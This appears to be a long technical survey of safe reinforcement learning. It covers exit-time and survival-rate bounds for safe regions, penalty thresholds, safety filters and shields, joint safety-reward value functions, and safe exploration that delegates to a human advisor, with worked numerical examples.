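For the fair walk, the mean exit time from cell x is x(L − x). To check this, note that averaging the formula over the two neighbouring cells gives x(L − x) − 1, exactly one step less. From the middle, the mean is L²/4. The average discount weight also has a simple formula:

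E[γ^σ] = 1/cosh(θL/2), where cosh θ = 1/γ.

Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh θ = (e^θ + e^(−θ))/2, and θ is about 0.142 for γ = 0.99. The maximum value is then 100, and a robot that starts in the middle has the following values:

| Width L | Mean exit time | Value | Jensen bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 54.3 | 63.4 |
| 40 | 400 | 88.4 | 98.2 |
| 60 | 900 | 97.2 | 99.99 |

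At L = 20, the mean exit time equals the effective horizon of 100 steps, and the robot still loses 46% of the maximum value. Reducing the loss to 10% requires a mean exit time of about 4.5 effective horizons, and reducing it to 1% requires about 14. The mean exit time must therefore be much longer than 1/(1−γ) before the region stops limiting the value.

A long mean exit time doesn't guarantee a high value. If the agent leaves after 1 step with probability 0.99 and after 99,901 steps otherwise, its mean exit time is 1,000 steps, but its value at γ = 0.99 is only 1.99. Similarly, from cell 1, near the edge of a strip with L = 20, the mean exit time is 19 steps, which gives a Jensen bound of 17.4. The true value is 11.7 because half the robots fall on their first step.

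Some control over the direction of movement can raise the achievable value as much as a lot of extra space. If the robot on a strip of width 20 can move towards the middle with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, its mean exit time from the middle rises from 100 to 630 steps. Its value rises from 54.3 to 88.4, about as much as doubling the strip's width would raise it. With this control, the mean exit time grows exponentially with the width, as expected from the gambler's ruin formula. At L = 40, it is almost 40,000 steps, compared with 400 without it.

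### The long-run survival rate

The mean exit time depends on where the agent starts. A region also has a survival rate that is the same for every starting state, if the agent's policy can take it from any state in the region to any other. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (2020) gives the standard construction, which keeps only the rows and columns of the transition probability matrix for states in the region. Some rows then sum to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of leaving. The n-th power of this restricted matrix contains the probabilities of moving between any two states in n steps without leaving the region.

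*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) restates the theorem that, for large n, the probability of surviving n steps shrinks in proportion to λ^n, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the restricted matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies some vector without changing its direction. The starting state affects only a constant factor in the survival probability.

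For the fair walk, the vector with entries sin(πx/L) is an eigenvector. The average of sin(π(x−1)/L) and sin(π(x+1)/L) is cos(π/L)·sin(πx/L), and the sine is zero at both cliffs, as required. Since all entries between the cliffs are positive, the eigenvalue cos(π/L) is the largest. For L = 20 it is 0.9877, so in the long run about 1.2% of the surviving robots fall at each step. Of the robots that start in the middle, 37% survive 100 steps and 11% survive 200. Doubling the width cuts the rate of falling to about a quarter.

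The survival rate is exact from the first step if the agent's starting state is drawn from the quasi-stationary distribution. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) shows that such an agent leaves the safe region with the same probability 1 − λ at each step. It also shows that the time of exit is independent of the exit location, so knowing how long a robot survived would not help predict which cliff it will fall from.

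In most cases, the distribution of surviving agents approaches the quasi-stationary distribution wherever the agents start. *Quasi-stationary and quasi-ergodic distributions in the Pelikan random map* (2026) assumes that its finite chains aren't periodic. The fair walk is periodic because the robot alternates between even and odd cells, so the distribution of survivors from a given cell keeps alternating too. The distribution would converge if the robot sometimes stayed in place.

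Starting from the quasi-stationary distribution, the agent's value is 1/(1 − γλ), which is 45.1 for L = 20 and γ = 0.99. The probability of leaving the region at each step, 1 − λ, acts like the constant hazard rate δ on the way back to C, but it depends on the shape of the region and the noise. To keep 90% of the maximum value, the agent needs 1 − λ to be at most about (1 − γ)/9. If we interpret discounting as a probability 1 − γ of the process stopping at each step, then leaving the region must be at most about one-ninth as likely as stopping.

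### Boundaries in continuous space

In a continuous state space, an agent can be arbitrarily close to a boundary, so it matters whether the value changes gradually or suddenly there. Suppose the state x moves according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the control, and that the permitted region consists of the states with h(x) ≤ 0. The inward-pointing condition requires a constant κ > 0 such that at every point of the boundary, some control satisfies

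∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −κ.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, so the agent can always move away from the boundary at some minimum speed. Colombo, Khalil and Rampazzo (2021), in *Rotational controls and uniqueness of constrained viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi PDE*, credit the condition to Petrov, who used it to study minimum travel times. Soner's *Optimal control with state space constraint I* (1986) proves that the optimal value under state constraints is uniformly continuous under an assumption of this kind, so states close enough together have nearly equal values, even at the boundary.

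The main step is to repair paths that violate the constraint. Colombo and colleagues explain that if a path leaves the permitted region by at most d, the condition guarantees a permitted path within a distance proportional to d of the original. The agent steers inwards for a short time, then returns to the original controls, repeating this a finite number of times if necessary. If the agent starts on the boundary and uses the controls of the best path from a nearby state just inside, the two paths stay close over a limited time, so the new one needs only a small repair. Rewards after that time add little value because they are discounted. The value at the boundary is therefore close to the value just inside.

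The condition fails for the car that brakes in front of a pedestrian, because a moving car that has reached the pedestrian can't reverse direction instantly. The condition also fails on the safe set S, because a car with just enough distance left to stop must brake fully, which keeps it on the edge of S rather than moving it inside. The same is true of deterministic systems in general wherever the edge of S lies inside the permitted region. If the agent could move strictly inwards from such an edge, it could also enter S from just outside, so those outside states would themselves be safe and belong to S.

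The value can then jump. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) gives the example of a boat crossing water with a current. Where the current is too strong for the boat to resist, a slightly different starting point can mean a much longer route, so the minimum travel time can be discontinuous.

In an intermediate case, the agent can get away from the boundary, but not directly. For example, a wheeled robot parallel to a wall can't move sideways. It has to turn by some angle a and then drive a distance b, which takes it about a·b away from the wall. If turning by one radian and driving one metre each take a second, the quickest way to gain a distance d is to choose a = b = √d, which takes 2√d seconds. Gaining one centimetre takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a robot that can drive straight away from the wall. Colombo and colleagues prove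 a result of this kind for systems with two controls, under further conditions on the boundary and the dynamics. The distance between the original path and the repaired one is then at most proportional to √d instead of d, which is still enough to make the value continuous up to the boundary.

Continuous noise requires a stronger condition. If the noise acts perpendicular to the boundary, it pushes an agent on the boundary across it almost immediately, however hard the agent steers inwards. *Weak Dynamic Programming for Generalized State Constraints*, a 2011 paper on controlled random processes, therefore assumes that some control switches off the noise near the boundary and that the remaining motion points inwards.

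### Safety margins and distant walls

Engineers often shrink the safe region by keeping the system some distance from the true boundary. *State-constraint static Hamilton-Jacobi equations in nested domains* (Kim, Tran and Tu, 2019) proves, under general assumptions on the dynamics and costs, that shrinking a ball of radius 1 by a margin of 1/k worsens the optimal value by at most C/k, where C doesn't depend on k. Halving the margin therefore halves the bound on the loss.

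A simplified version of one of their examples shows that the loss can be proportional to the margin. An agent on a line can stand still or move right at a speed of up to 1. Its reward per unit of time equals its speed, and it discounts at rate 1. If a wall is a distance y away, the agent walks to it at full speed and then earns nothing more, so its value is 1 − e^(−y). If the wall starts at y = 1, moving it 0.1 closer reduces the value from 0.632 to 0.593. If the wall starts at y = 0.1, the same move puts it at the agent's position and reduces the value from 0.095 to 0.

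The result depends on the ball keeping its shape as it shrinks. If two rooms are connected only by a passage 0.1 wide, a margin of 0.05 on each side closes the passage, and the loss jumps as it did when the ring lost a cell.

A distant wall has little effect on the achievable value. Kim and colleagues compare a ball of radius k with unlimited space and show that, under a convexity assumption, the loss at a fixed starting point shrinks exponentially as k grows. Their agent follows the best unrestricted path until it reaches the wall, then stops. Because its speed is limited, reaching the wall takes time proportional to the distance, and the value remaining by then is heavily discounted. In the example, a wall five units away reduces the value by e^(−5), or 0.7%. At the wall, however, the loss is 1 regardless of the region's size.

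The same argument works in an MDP. Let the agent follow an unrestricted optimal policy until that policy calls for an action that could leave R, and then switch to any policy that stays in R. If the switch happens after σ′ steps, the agent gives up at most all of the value that remains, so

V\*(s) − V_R(s) ≤ E[γ^σ′]/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, an agent whose best plan stays clear of the boundary for the first 300 steps loses at most 4.9% of the maximum value by respecting the boundary. The bound is not useful for the robot with the launcher on cell 3, because the robot's best policy breaks the rule on the first step.

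### When the world outside is unknown

An agent often knows only part of its surroundings and plans with a model that is wrong elsewhere. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, bound the resulting error with a "generalised induced inequality", which follows from an earlier lemma by Strehl and Littman. Suppose two worlds are identical on a set of states Ω, and a policy starting from s leaves Ω with probability P. If values lie between 0 and V_max, the policy's value from s in one world is at least its value in the other minus V_max·P.

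The proof works like the earlier comparison of worlds with and without a hazard. The two histories can differ only if the agent leaves Ω, in which case their total rewards differ by at most V_max.

In the algorithm of Wachi and colleagues, Ω is the region that the agent has identified as safe based on its measurements. After enough exploration, the agent leaves Ω only if its safety estimates are wrong, which happens with probability at most δ_g. The possibility of leaving Ω therefore adds at most V_max·δ_g to the shortfall from the optimal value. In their grid experiment, δ_g is 0.05, so this term allows a loss of up to 5% of the maximum value, in addition to the loss from errors in the estimated rewards.

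The inequality is too loose for a discounted agent that leaves late. In the fair walk, the agent is certain to leave eventually, so P = 1 and the inequality allows the maximum error. Rewards before the exit are the same in both worlds, so the error is at most E[γ^σ]/(1−γ), where σ is now the time of leaving Ω. If Ω is a strip of width 40 and the robot starts in the middle, the error at γ = 0.99 is at most 11.6, out of a maximum of 100.

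A percentile of the exit time gives a useful upper limit on E[γ^σ], but the mean does not. If the agent leaves the known region Ω within n steps with probability at most q, then E[γ^σ] is at most q + γ^n. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the agent stays in Ω for 460 steps with probability 99%, it can misjudge its normalised value by at most 0.02, whatever lies outside Ω.

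## How much return do penalties and safety filters give up?

On cell 3, a method that keeps the robot out of U for certain can achieve a normalised value of at most 0.590 at γ = 0.9, by walking, compared with 0.855 using the launcher. A method loses more if it steers the robot to a safe policy that is worse than walking. A claim that safety gives up no return should therefore state which policy it compares with. Most of the results below compare with the best safe policy, but the one on intrinsic fear compares with the best unrestricted policy.

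### How large must a penalty be?

The simplest way to discourage an agent from entering U is to subtract a one-time penalty P when it does. Call a choice unsafe if it can take the agent out of the safe set S. Suppose that after any unsafe choice the agent enters U within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does next. Then:

1. The rewards that follow an unsafe choice are worth at most 1/(1−γ).
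2. The expected discounted penalty is at least qγ^H·P, because with probability q the agent pays by step H.
3. A safe policy never pays, and its value is at least 0.

Every safe policy is therefore better than an unsafe choice if

P > 1/((1−γ)qγ^H).

For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this threshold is about 111 if q = 1 and about 1,106 if q = 0.1.

Step 1 overestimates the return of a failing run, since an agent in U earns no further reward. A run that fails within H steps collects at most (1−γ^H)/(1−γ), and using this bound lowers the threshold by exactly 1/(1−γ). The lost future reward already acts as a penalty of up to 100.

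| H | q | Simple threshold | Threshold if reward stops in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 111 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,106 | 1,006 |
| 100 | 1 | 273 | 173 |
| 500 | 1 | 15,220 | 15,120 |

The simple threshold remains valid if the agent can go on earning up to 1 per step after it enters U.

Suitable values of H and q exist in every finite MDP. If the deletion procedure for S removes a state in round k, every action there has some chance of leading to U or to a state removed earlier. The agent therefore enters U within k steps with probability at least p_min^k, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. Setting q from this bound can make the threshold enormous, and the threshold is loose even with good values of H and q. On the robot's line at γ = 0.9, H = 3 and q = 0.05 cover both the launcher and a step onto the gravel. The simple threshold is then 274, but any penalty above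 59 makes the robot walk.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough for deterministic systems, in both discrete and continuous time. They call the resulting value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure from every state in S and is also the best of the safe policies. In discrete time, any penalty above the following level suffices:

[R·(1−γ^(F+1))/(1−γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min]/γ^F.

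Here F is the longest possible time to failure from a state outside S, and R is the highest reward in such a state. The reward r_out is the highest for a choice that leads outside S, and r_in is the lowest for a choice that leads into S. V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy over S. With γ = 0.99, F = 9, R = r_out = 1 and r_in = V_min = 0, the level is 11.6. This is one higher than the 10.6 in the table because the formula allows for a reward in the failure state. If V_min were 50, the level would be negative, so the agent would stay safe without a penalty.

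Besides deterministic dynamics, the theorem requires a finite F and a risk budget of exactly zero. A penalty above the threshold doesn't change the values in S, because an optimal agent there never incurs it, so in theory no penalty is too large. Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice a very large penalty can spoil exploration or make the numerical problem badly conditioned, so the smallest sufficient penalty is preferable.

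In one of their examples, the smallest sufficient penalty depends on how heavily a robot discounts the future. The robot is on a shelf and loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes five units. If it falls off the near edge instead, it gains 1 per unit of time during the fall, which lasts one unit. The smallest sufficient penalty is 27 if the robot discounts over a time scale of 0.25. It drops to 4.4 for a time scale of 1, because the robot gives more weight to the impact, and rises to 5.4 for a time scale of 10, because the robot also gives more weight to the losses along the shelf.

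A badly designed reward has a similar effect. In a simulated satellite with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty works if the only reward is for resting at the target orbit. If the satellite instead gets a reward of 1 whenever it is near the right altitude, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111 (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). The satellite also gets this second reward while passing through the right altitude on its way to a crash.

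The factor γ^F in the denominator is also a reason to penalise failure early. If a designer can recognise a doomed state 499 steps before the crash and apply the penalty there, H falls from 500 to 1, and the threshold in the last column of the table falls from 15,120 to about 1.

Thomas and colleagues set the penalty directly from the horizon H. Their agent receives a penalty of C at every step after a failure, forever, and for rewards between 0 and 1 they require C > 1/γ^H − 1. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. They used these values of γ and H for four simulated robots and recalculated C as the agent observed new rewards. Their method achieved similar or better returns than the model-free safe methods they compared it with, with far fewer violations. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but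 slower learning.

Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random dynamics, in which an acceptable choice may end in U with probability p. For q = 0.1 and p = 0.05, it gives a one-time penalty of about 2,249, more than twice the figure for p = 0. The formula has qγ^H − p in its denominator, so it works only if qγ^H is greater than p. However, they use the same p as the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable choices, and they note that q can then be at most p, so no penalty satisfies their inequality. The argument needs a gap in risk between the choices it allows and those it rules out, as there is when the safe choices carry no risk.

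Penalties are also a poor way to permit a small amount of risk. On cell 3, the robot always uses the launcher if the penalty is below 59 and never uses it if the penalty is above 59. At exactly 59, the two options are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always launching. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example, where the best policy within the risk budget takes the unsafe action one time in ten. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes this policy optimal, but that penalty also makes constant failure optimal.

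If noise leaves S empty, as on the strip between two cliffs, the agent cannot avoid the penalty, and a large penalty outweighs the reward. The agent then mostly tries to minimize E[γ^σ], where σ is the time of the fall. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such systems and recommend bounding risk instead.

### Penalising states near a catastrophe

The agent learns nothing from a penalty in U until it fails, and it may later forget what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reports that neural-network agents keep returning to catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, its recent training data contain no examples of them, and the network forgets. The paper's remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe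 within a few steps. This network trains on a permanent store of states that preceded past catastrophes and on a separate store of safe states. The method then multiplies the estimated probability by a "fear factor" λ and subtracts the result from the agent's learning target.

The penalty now falls on permitted states, so it can distort good behaviour. Lipton and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the policy that is optimal with the penalty has a normalised return in the original problem of at least

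best unrestricted return − λε,

where ε is the probability that the best unrestricted policy visits the penalised zone. To see why, give that policy the penalty. Its return falls by at most λε, so the optimum with the penalty is at least as high as what remains. Removing the penalty afterwards can only raise the return.

The relevant measure of the zone's size is thus ε, not the number of states in it. Even a zone of a million states doesn't reduce return if the best policy never goes there. But if the only good charger is inside the zone and another place gives a reward of 0.5 per step, any λ above 0.5 drives a robot that discounts future reward only slightly away from the charger and halves its long-run reward.

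With discounting, ε must be the discounted share of time spent in the zone. Suppose the zone is cells 3 and 4, and the robot starts on cell 3 with γ = 0.99. It is certain to visit the zone, but its two steps there make up only 0.01 × (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.02 of the total weight. With λ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.01. The return-time bound generalizes this. If the best policy takes T steps on average to leave the zone and then stays out, the discounted share is at most 1 − γ^T by Jensen's inequality, so the loss is at most λ(1 − γ^T).

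The theorem does not establish whether the resulting policy is safe. A larger λ discourages catastrophe more but also weakens the guarantee on return, unless ε is zero. With λ = 100, even a policy that spends a thousandth of its time in the zone could lose 0.1. The fear network also makes errors, and a further theorem shows that these errors cause less loss as the network gets more training data. In tests on Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, the method earned more reward in both Seaquest and Asteroids and lost fewer lives in Asteroids.

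### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and substitutes another if necessary. Whether this must reduce performance is a long-standing dispute. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not, provided the filter is permissive enough. Their "perfect" filter satisfies two conditions in every state of S:

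- Whatever the agent proposes, the action that the filter passes on keeps the agent in S with certainty.
- If the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it alone.

The filter can be treated as part of the environment. The first condition ensures that the agent can carry out only safe actions, and the second ensures that it can carry out all of them. The agent can therefore carry out the same actions in the filtered problem as in the original problem restricted to safe actions, so the two problems have the same optimal values. If a learned policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered problem, that policy combined with the filter is within ε of the best safe policy.

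The filtered problem is also an ordinary MDP with bounded rewards, so any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on such problems converges here too, as long as its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. Oh and colleagues further assume that every episode starts in S and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

The agent has to learn with the filter in place. Suppose the robot learned without one and chooses the launcher on cell 3. If an engineer then adds a perfect filter that replaces unsafe actions with "stay", the robot tries to launch at every step, never moves and earns nothing. A robot that learned with the same filter would have found that launching has the same effect as staying, so it would walk instead and get a value of 0.590.

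Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with a simulated two-wheeled car and five random seeds per method. In Goal, the car drives to a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns more the faster it drives around a circle inside the wall. They compared two filters, both of which rely on a learned fallback policy:

- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and it accepts the action if the car comes to a stop within 100 steps without a violation.
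- The value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the state is safe.

During 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, the rollout filter had no violations on any seed. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than both an ordinary learner whose episodes end at a violation and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method for constrained MDPs. These counts cover only the training of the task policy, not the separate two million simulator steps used to train the fallback policy.

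On Goal, both filtered agents and the ordinary learner ended with nearly the same return, and CPO reached that return only with much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter had a clearly higher return than all the others. Removing options cannot raise the optimum, so the ordinary learner must have stopped short of the best policy available to it. The filter probably helped by keeping crashes out of the training data.

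The rollout filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it can reject a safe action if the fallback policy needs 101 steps to stop the car. A slow or clumsy fallback policy therefore makes this kind of filter more conservative.

### What a conservative filter costs

If a filter blocks some safe actions, the equality of optimal values can fail. Suppose the good charger is on cell 3 and gives a reward of 1 per step, while cells 8 to 10 give only 0.5. With a perfect filter, a robot on cell 5 walks two steps to the charger and has a normalised value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9. If the filter instead keeps a margin of one cell, it blocks every move onto cell 3, although the ground there is firm. The robot's best option is then to walk three steps the other way, for a value of 0.5 × 0.729 ≈ 0.365. Raising γ doesn't close the gap, because the two values approach 1 and 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

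On the original line, the same margin would not reduce the return of a robot on cell 5, because going near cell 3 would not increase its return. The second condition on a perfect filter is therefore stronger than necessary. It could require only that the filter allow the actions of one best safe policy in the states the agent reaches under that policy.

When a filter does get in the way, the return-time bound limits the damage. Let the agent follow the best safe policy and carry out some other safe action whenever the filter intervenes. Each intervention costs at most 1 in immediate reward, plus the difference in value between the state the agent reaches and the one it wanted to reach. That difference is at most the diameter D, counting only travel within S. If M is the expected discounted number of interventions, the total loss is at most

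M(1 + D).

On cells 3 to 10, D is 7, so two interventions reduce the return by at most 16 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound is useless for a robot that keeps trying to step onto the forbidden charger, because the filter then intervenes at every step and M can approach 100. Occasional interventions lose little return if the agent can move between cells quickly, but a filter that permanently blocks the route to the best cell may lose almost all of it.

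### Permitting a limited risk

A perfect filter allows no risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) extends the idea to agents that may enter U with probability at most p over the whole run. The method adds to each state a remaining risk allowance, which starts at p. With each action, the agent also chooses the allowance it will have in each possible next state. The shield ensures that the probability-weighted average of these new allowances does not exceed the current one, and that no next state receives less than an upper estimate of the smallest risk achievable from there.

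With an allowance of 0.05 on cell 3, the robot may use the launcher. It assigns an allowance of 1 to the fall and 0 to the charging area, which averages 0.05, so it has no allowance left after a successful launch. With an allowance of 0.02, it can launch with probability 0.4 and walk otherwise. At γ = 0.9 this has a normalised value of 0.4 × 0.855 + 0.6 × 0.590 ≈ 0.696, between the values of always walking and always launching. A penalty could not have singled out this mixture. The shield counts late falls in full, so the robot cannot take more risk within its allowance by postponing a fall, as it could in a constrained MDP with discounted costs.

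The shield guarantees that every policy that depends only on the current state and allowance enters U with probability at most p, both during and after training. If the estimates of the smallest achievable risk are exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much as any policy within the risk limit. If the estimates are slightly too high, the loss in return tends to zero as they improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p.

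The designer must know the part of the dynamics that affects safety to compute the estimates. This is a strong assumption, but the rest of the dynamics can remain unknown. In a Pacman game, the shield needed a model of the player and the ghost but not of the coins, and that model still had more than 100,000 states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested six environments with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six, and it reached or came close to the maximum reward in the four grid worlds where that maximum was 1. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent when the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a detour.

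### Combining safety and reward in one value function

A filter needs an estimate of which actions are safe before the agent starts to learn the task. In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed learning the safety estimate and the task together. Their method uses a safety margin g that is negative in U, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state is roughly the smallest margin the agent will have from then on under its current policy. Their joint Bellman operator, the update rule for the value function, caps the value of future reward at this safety value. If a policy leads to a violation, its safety value is negative, so the capped value is also negative however much reward the policy is expected to earn.

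The cap can also affect safe policies, because it compares a margin, perhaps in metres, with a sum of rewards. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply g by a scale factor K. Let δ be the smallest safety value, before scaling, that any of the safe policies under consideration has in S, and let R be the highest reward. The sum that the cap applies to is at most R + R/(1−γ), so the cap never interferes if Kδ is at least that large, which means

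K ≥ (2−γ)R/((1−γ)δ).

For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the required K is 101/δ, so a margin of δ = 0.1 requires K = 1,010 and a margin of 0.001 requires K = 101,000. If δ is zero, no finite K guarantees the best safe value. Rao and colleagues show that the remaining loss is then at most that of a conservative filter that keeps a margin of (2−γ)R/((1−γ)K) everywhere, assuming that some policy can keep that margin. Increasing K removes the loss only if the best achievable value changes continuously as the margin shrinks, and a large K can make learning numerically unstable. In practice, Rao and colleagues set K as high as they can.

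They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated control tasks in which an adversary disturbs the agent, with 1,500 test runs per task. The table compares its mean reward and mean safety cost on six of them with those of a least-restrictive safety filter:

| Task | Joint policy: reward | Joint policy: cost | Filter: reward | Filter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 |
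| Inverted pendulum | 999 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 |
| Ant with speed limit (v0) | 941 | 0.00 | 674 | 0.05 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783 | 0.00 | 986 | 0.01 |
| Walker with speed limit (v0) | 1,842 | 0.01 | 547 | 0.35 |

The joint policy earned more than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks, and its highest mean cost was 0.03, on Hopper. Methods that adjust a penalty on expected cost during training earned clearly more on some tasks, but with more violations. On Walker, for example, one such method earned a return of 3,963 at a mean cost of 0.25. The joint policy's small remaining costs are consistent with the theory, whose guarantee covers exact values in a finite MDP, not neural-network estimates.

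These results seem to conflict with those of Oh and colleagues, whose filtered agents lost no return. But the theorem on perfect filters allows a filtered agent to do badly if a learned filter blocks safe actions or the task policy is far from optimal. Rao and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a task policy that ignores safety keeps trying to cross the boundary, causing jittery interventions. The robot that tries to launch from cell 3 at every step is an extreme case.

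## How do the bounds help an agent that must learn where the unsafe states are?

Most of the bounds so far concern an agent that already knows how to act. An agent that doesn't know this loses reward while it learns. Researchers measure this loss by regret, which is the optimal value from the starting state minus the expected value the agent obtains. Normalised regret lies between 0 and 1. Regret counts every step from the first, so a robot that falls off a cliff can't reduce its regret by learning the optimal policy afterwards. The usual goal is for normalised regret to tend to 0 as γ approaches 1, which means that the total loss grows more slowly than the effective horizon.

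If every mistake is recoverable, the return-time bound makes this goal achievable. Like an intervention by a safety filter, a mistake reduces value by at most 1 + T if the agent needs T steps on average to get back to where it would otherwise have been. An agent that makes m mistakes therefore has a normalised regret of at most (1−γ)·m·(1+T). At γ = 0.9999 and T = 10, a hundred mistakes give a regret of at most 0.11. If there are traps, a single mistake can lose nearly all the value, so counting mistakes no longer gives a useful bound.

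### Two worlds that look the same

In an example by Kosoy, an agent chooses between two actions, a and b. It earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it chooses a, but choosing b even once takes it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second world is identical except that a and b are swapped.

Before its first action, the agent has observed nothing that distinguishes the two worlds. Let q be the probability that it takes action a first. It enters the trap with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Entering the trap lowers normalised value by γ, since the agent still collects the first step's reward, so the regret in that world is at least γ/2. Choosing the first action by a fair coin toss gives a regret of exactly γ/2 in each world, and no learning algorithm can do better in both. If only one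 of ten actions is safe, the same argument gives 0.9γ.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Most learning theory avoids it by assuming that there are no traps or that someone resets the agent after each episode. A less obvious way to avoid it is to measure regret only from the state the agent has reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all actions there are equally good. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter if they are designed for a wide enough range of environments.

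An agent with only one attempt therefore needs outside information. It may have prior knowledge of the dynamics, be able to judge a state before entering it, or have someone to ask.

### Exploring only where return is likely

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) rely on prior knowledge. Their agent has a home state and a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible set of transition probabilities. It may explore only in ways that give it at least a chosen probability of getting home if an operator recalls it at a random time. The recall comes with probability 1−γ at each step, as in the stopping interpretation of discounting.

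This condition applies to whole plans and cannot be reduced to a list of permitted actions. If the required probability is 0.95, a plan in which the robot uses the launcher once is acceptable, but one in which it keeps walking back to cell 3 and launching again is not.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that two simpler conditions fail. The first requires only that a way home exist in each possible world. Suppose the way home is through the left door in half of the possible worlds and through the right door in the others, and the wrong door is fatal. A way home always exists, but the robot finds it only half the time. The second condition is checked in a single model that averages the possible worlds. Suppose the only door out of a room either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so a robot that keeps trying is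 certain to get out. In reality, it gets out with probability 1/2, however many times it tries.

Deciding whether any plan meets the proper condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easy to check. They plan with the averaged model and subtract a correction for uncertainty at each step. The correction is the expected amount by which the true transition probabilities fall short of their averages, summed over the possible next states.

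Each of the two outcomes of trying the door has an average probability of 1/2 but a true probability of 0 in half the worlds, so the expected shortfall is 1/4 for each outcome and 1/2 in total. The corrected estimate v of the probability of getting out satisfies v = −1/2 + 1/2 + v/2, which gives v = 0. This is far too cautious, since the true probability is 1/2. If the robot is already 99% sure that the door works, the estimate is 0.98 and the true probability is 0.99. The method therefore becomes accurate as the agent learns, provided that the agent can learn about a door before its return depends on that door.

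The agent first computes the return policy with the highest corrected probability of getting home. It then looks for the exploration policy that visits the least-known transitions while meeting the safety constraint. After taking one step, it updates its belief and plans again. This worked in experiments on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells. The constraint limits the probability p of never returning but ignores the return time, so it treats a million-step route home the same as a five-step one.

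A later method uses measurements of nearby places to estimate whether a state is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests it with a rover exploring an area of 120 by 70 metres that contains a crater. With a version that checked whether each state was safe, but not whether the rover could get back from it, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the full method, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

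### Delegating when safety is uncertain

Neither method comes with a bound on regret. Kosoy obtains one by giving the agent an advisor, such as a human operator. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action and the resulting state. The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The agent knows the reward of every state.

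The advisor has to meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value, meaning one that lowers the expected V⁰.
- In every state, it takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability greater than ε.

On cell 3, the first condition rules out the launcher and a step onto the gravel. The second condition is weak, because with ε just below 0.01, the advisor may walk right in only 1% of steps and stand still in the rest. Copying the advisor can therefore be a bad strategy. In a task where every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random qualifies for a small enough ε. If only one of ten buttons gives a reward, an agent that always delegates to such an advisor gets a tenth of the reward it could.

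The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It begins with equal belief in all N hypotheses.
2. At the start of each interval of ℓ steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and it plans to follow the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action here according to every hypothesis it still considers. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
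4. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any action the advisor took. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check in step 3, and it delegates when there are none.

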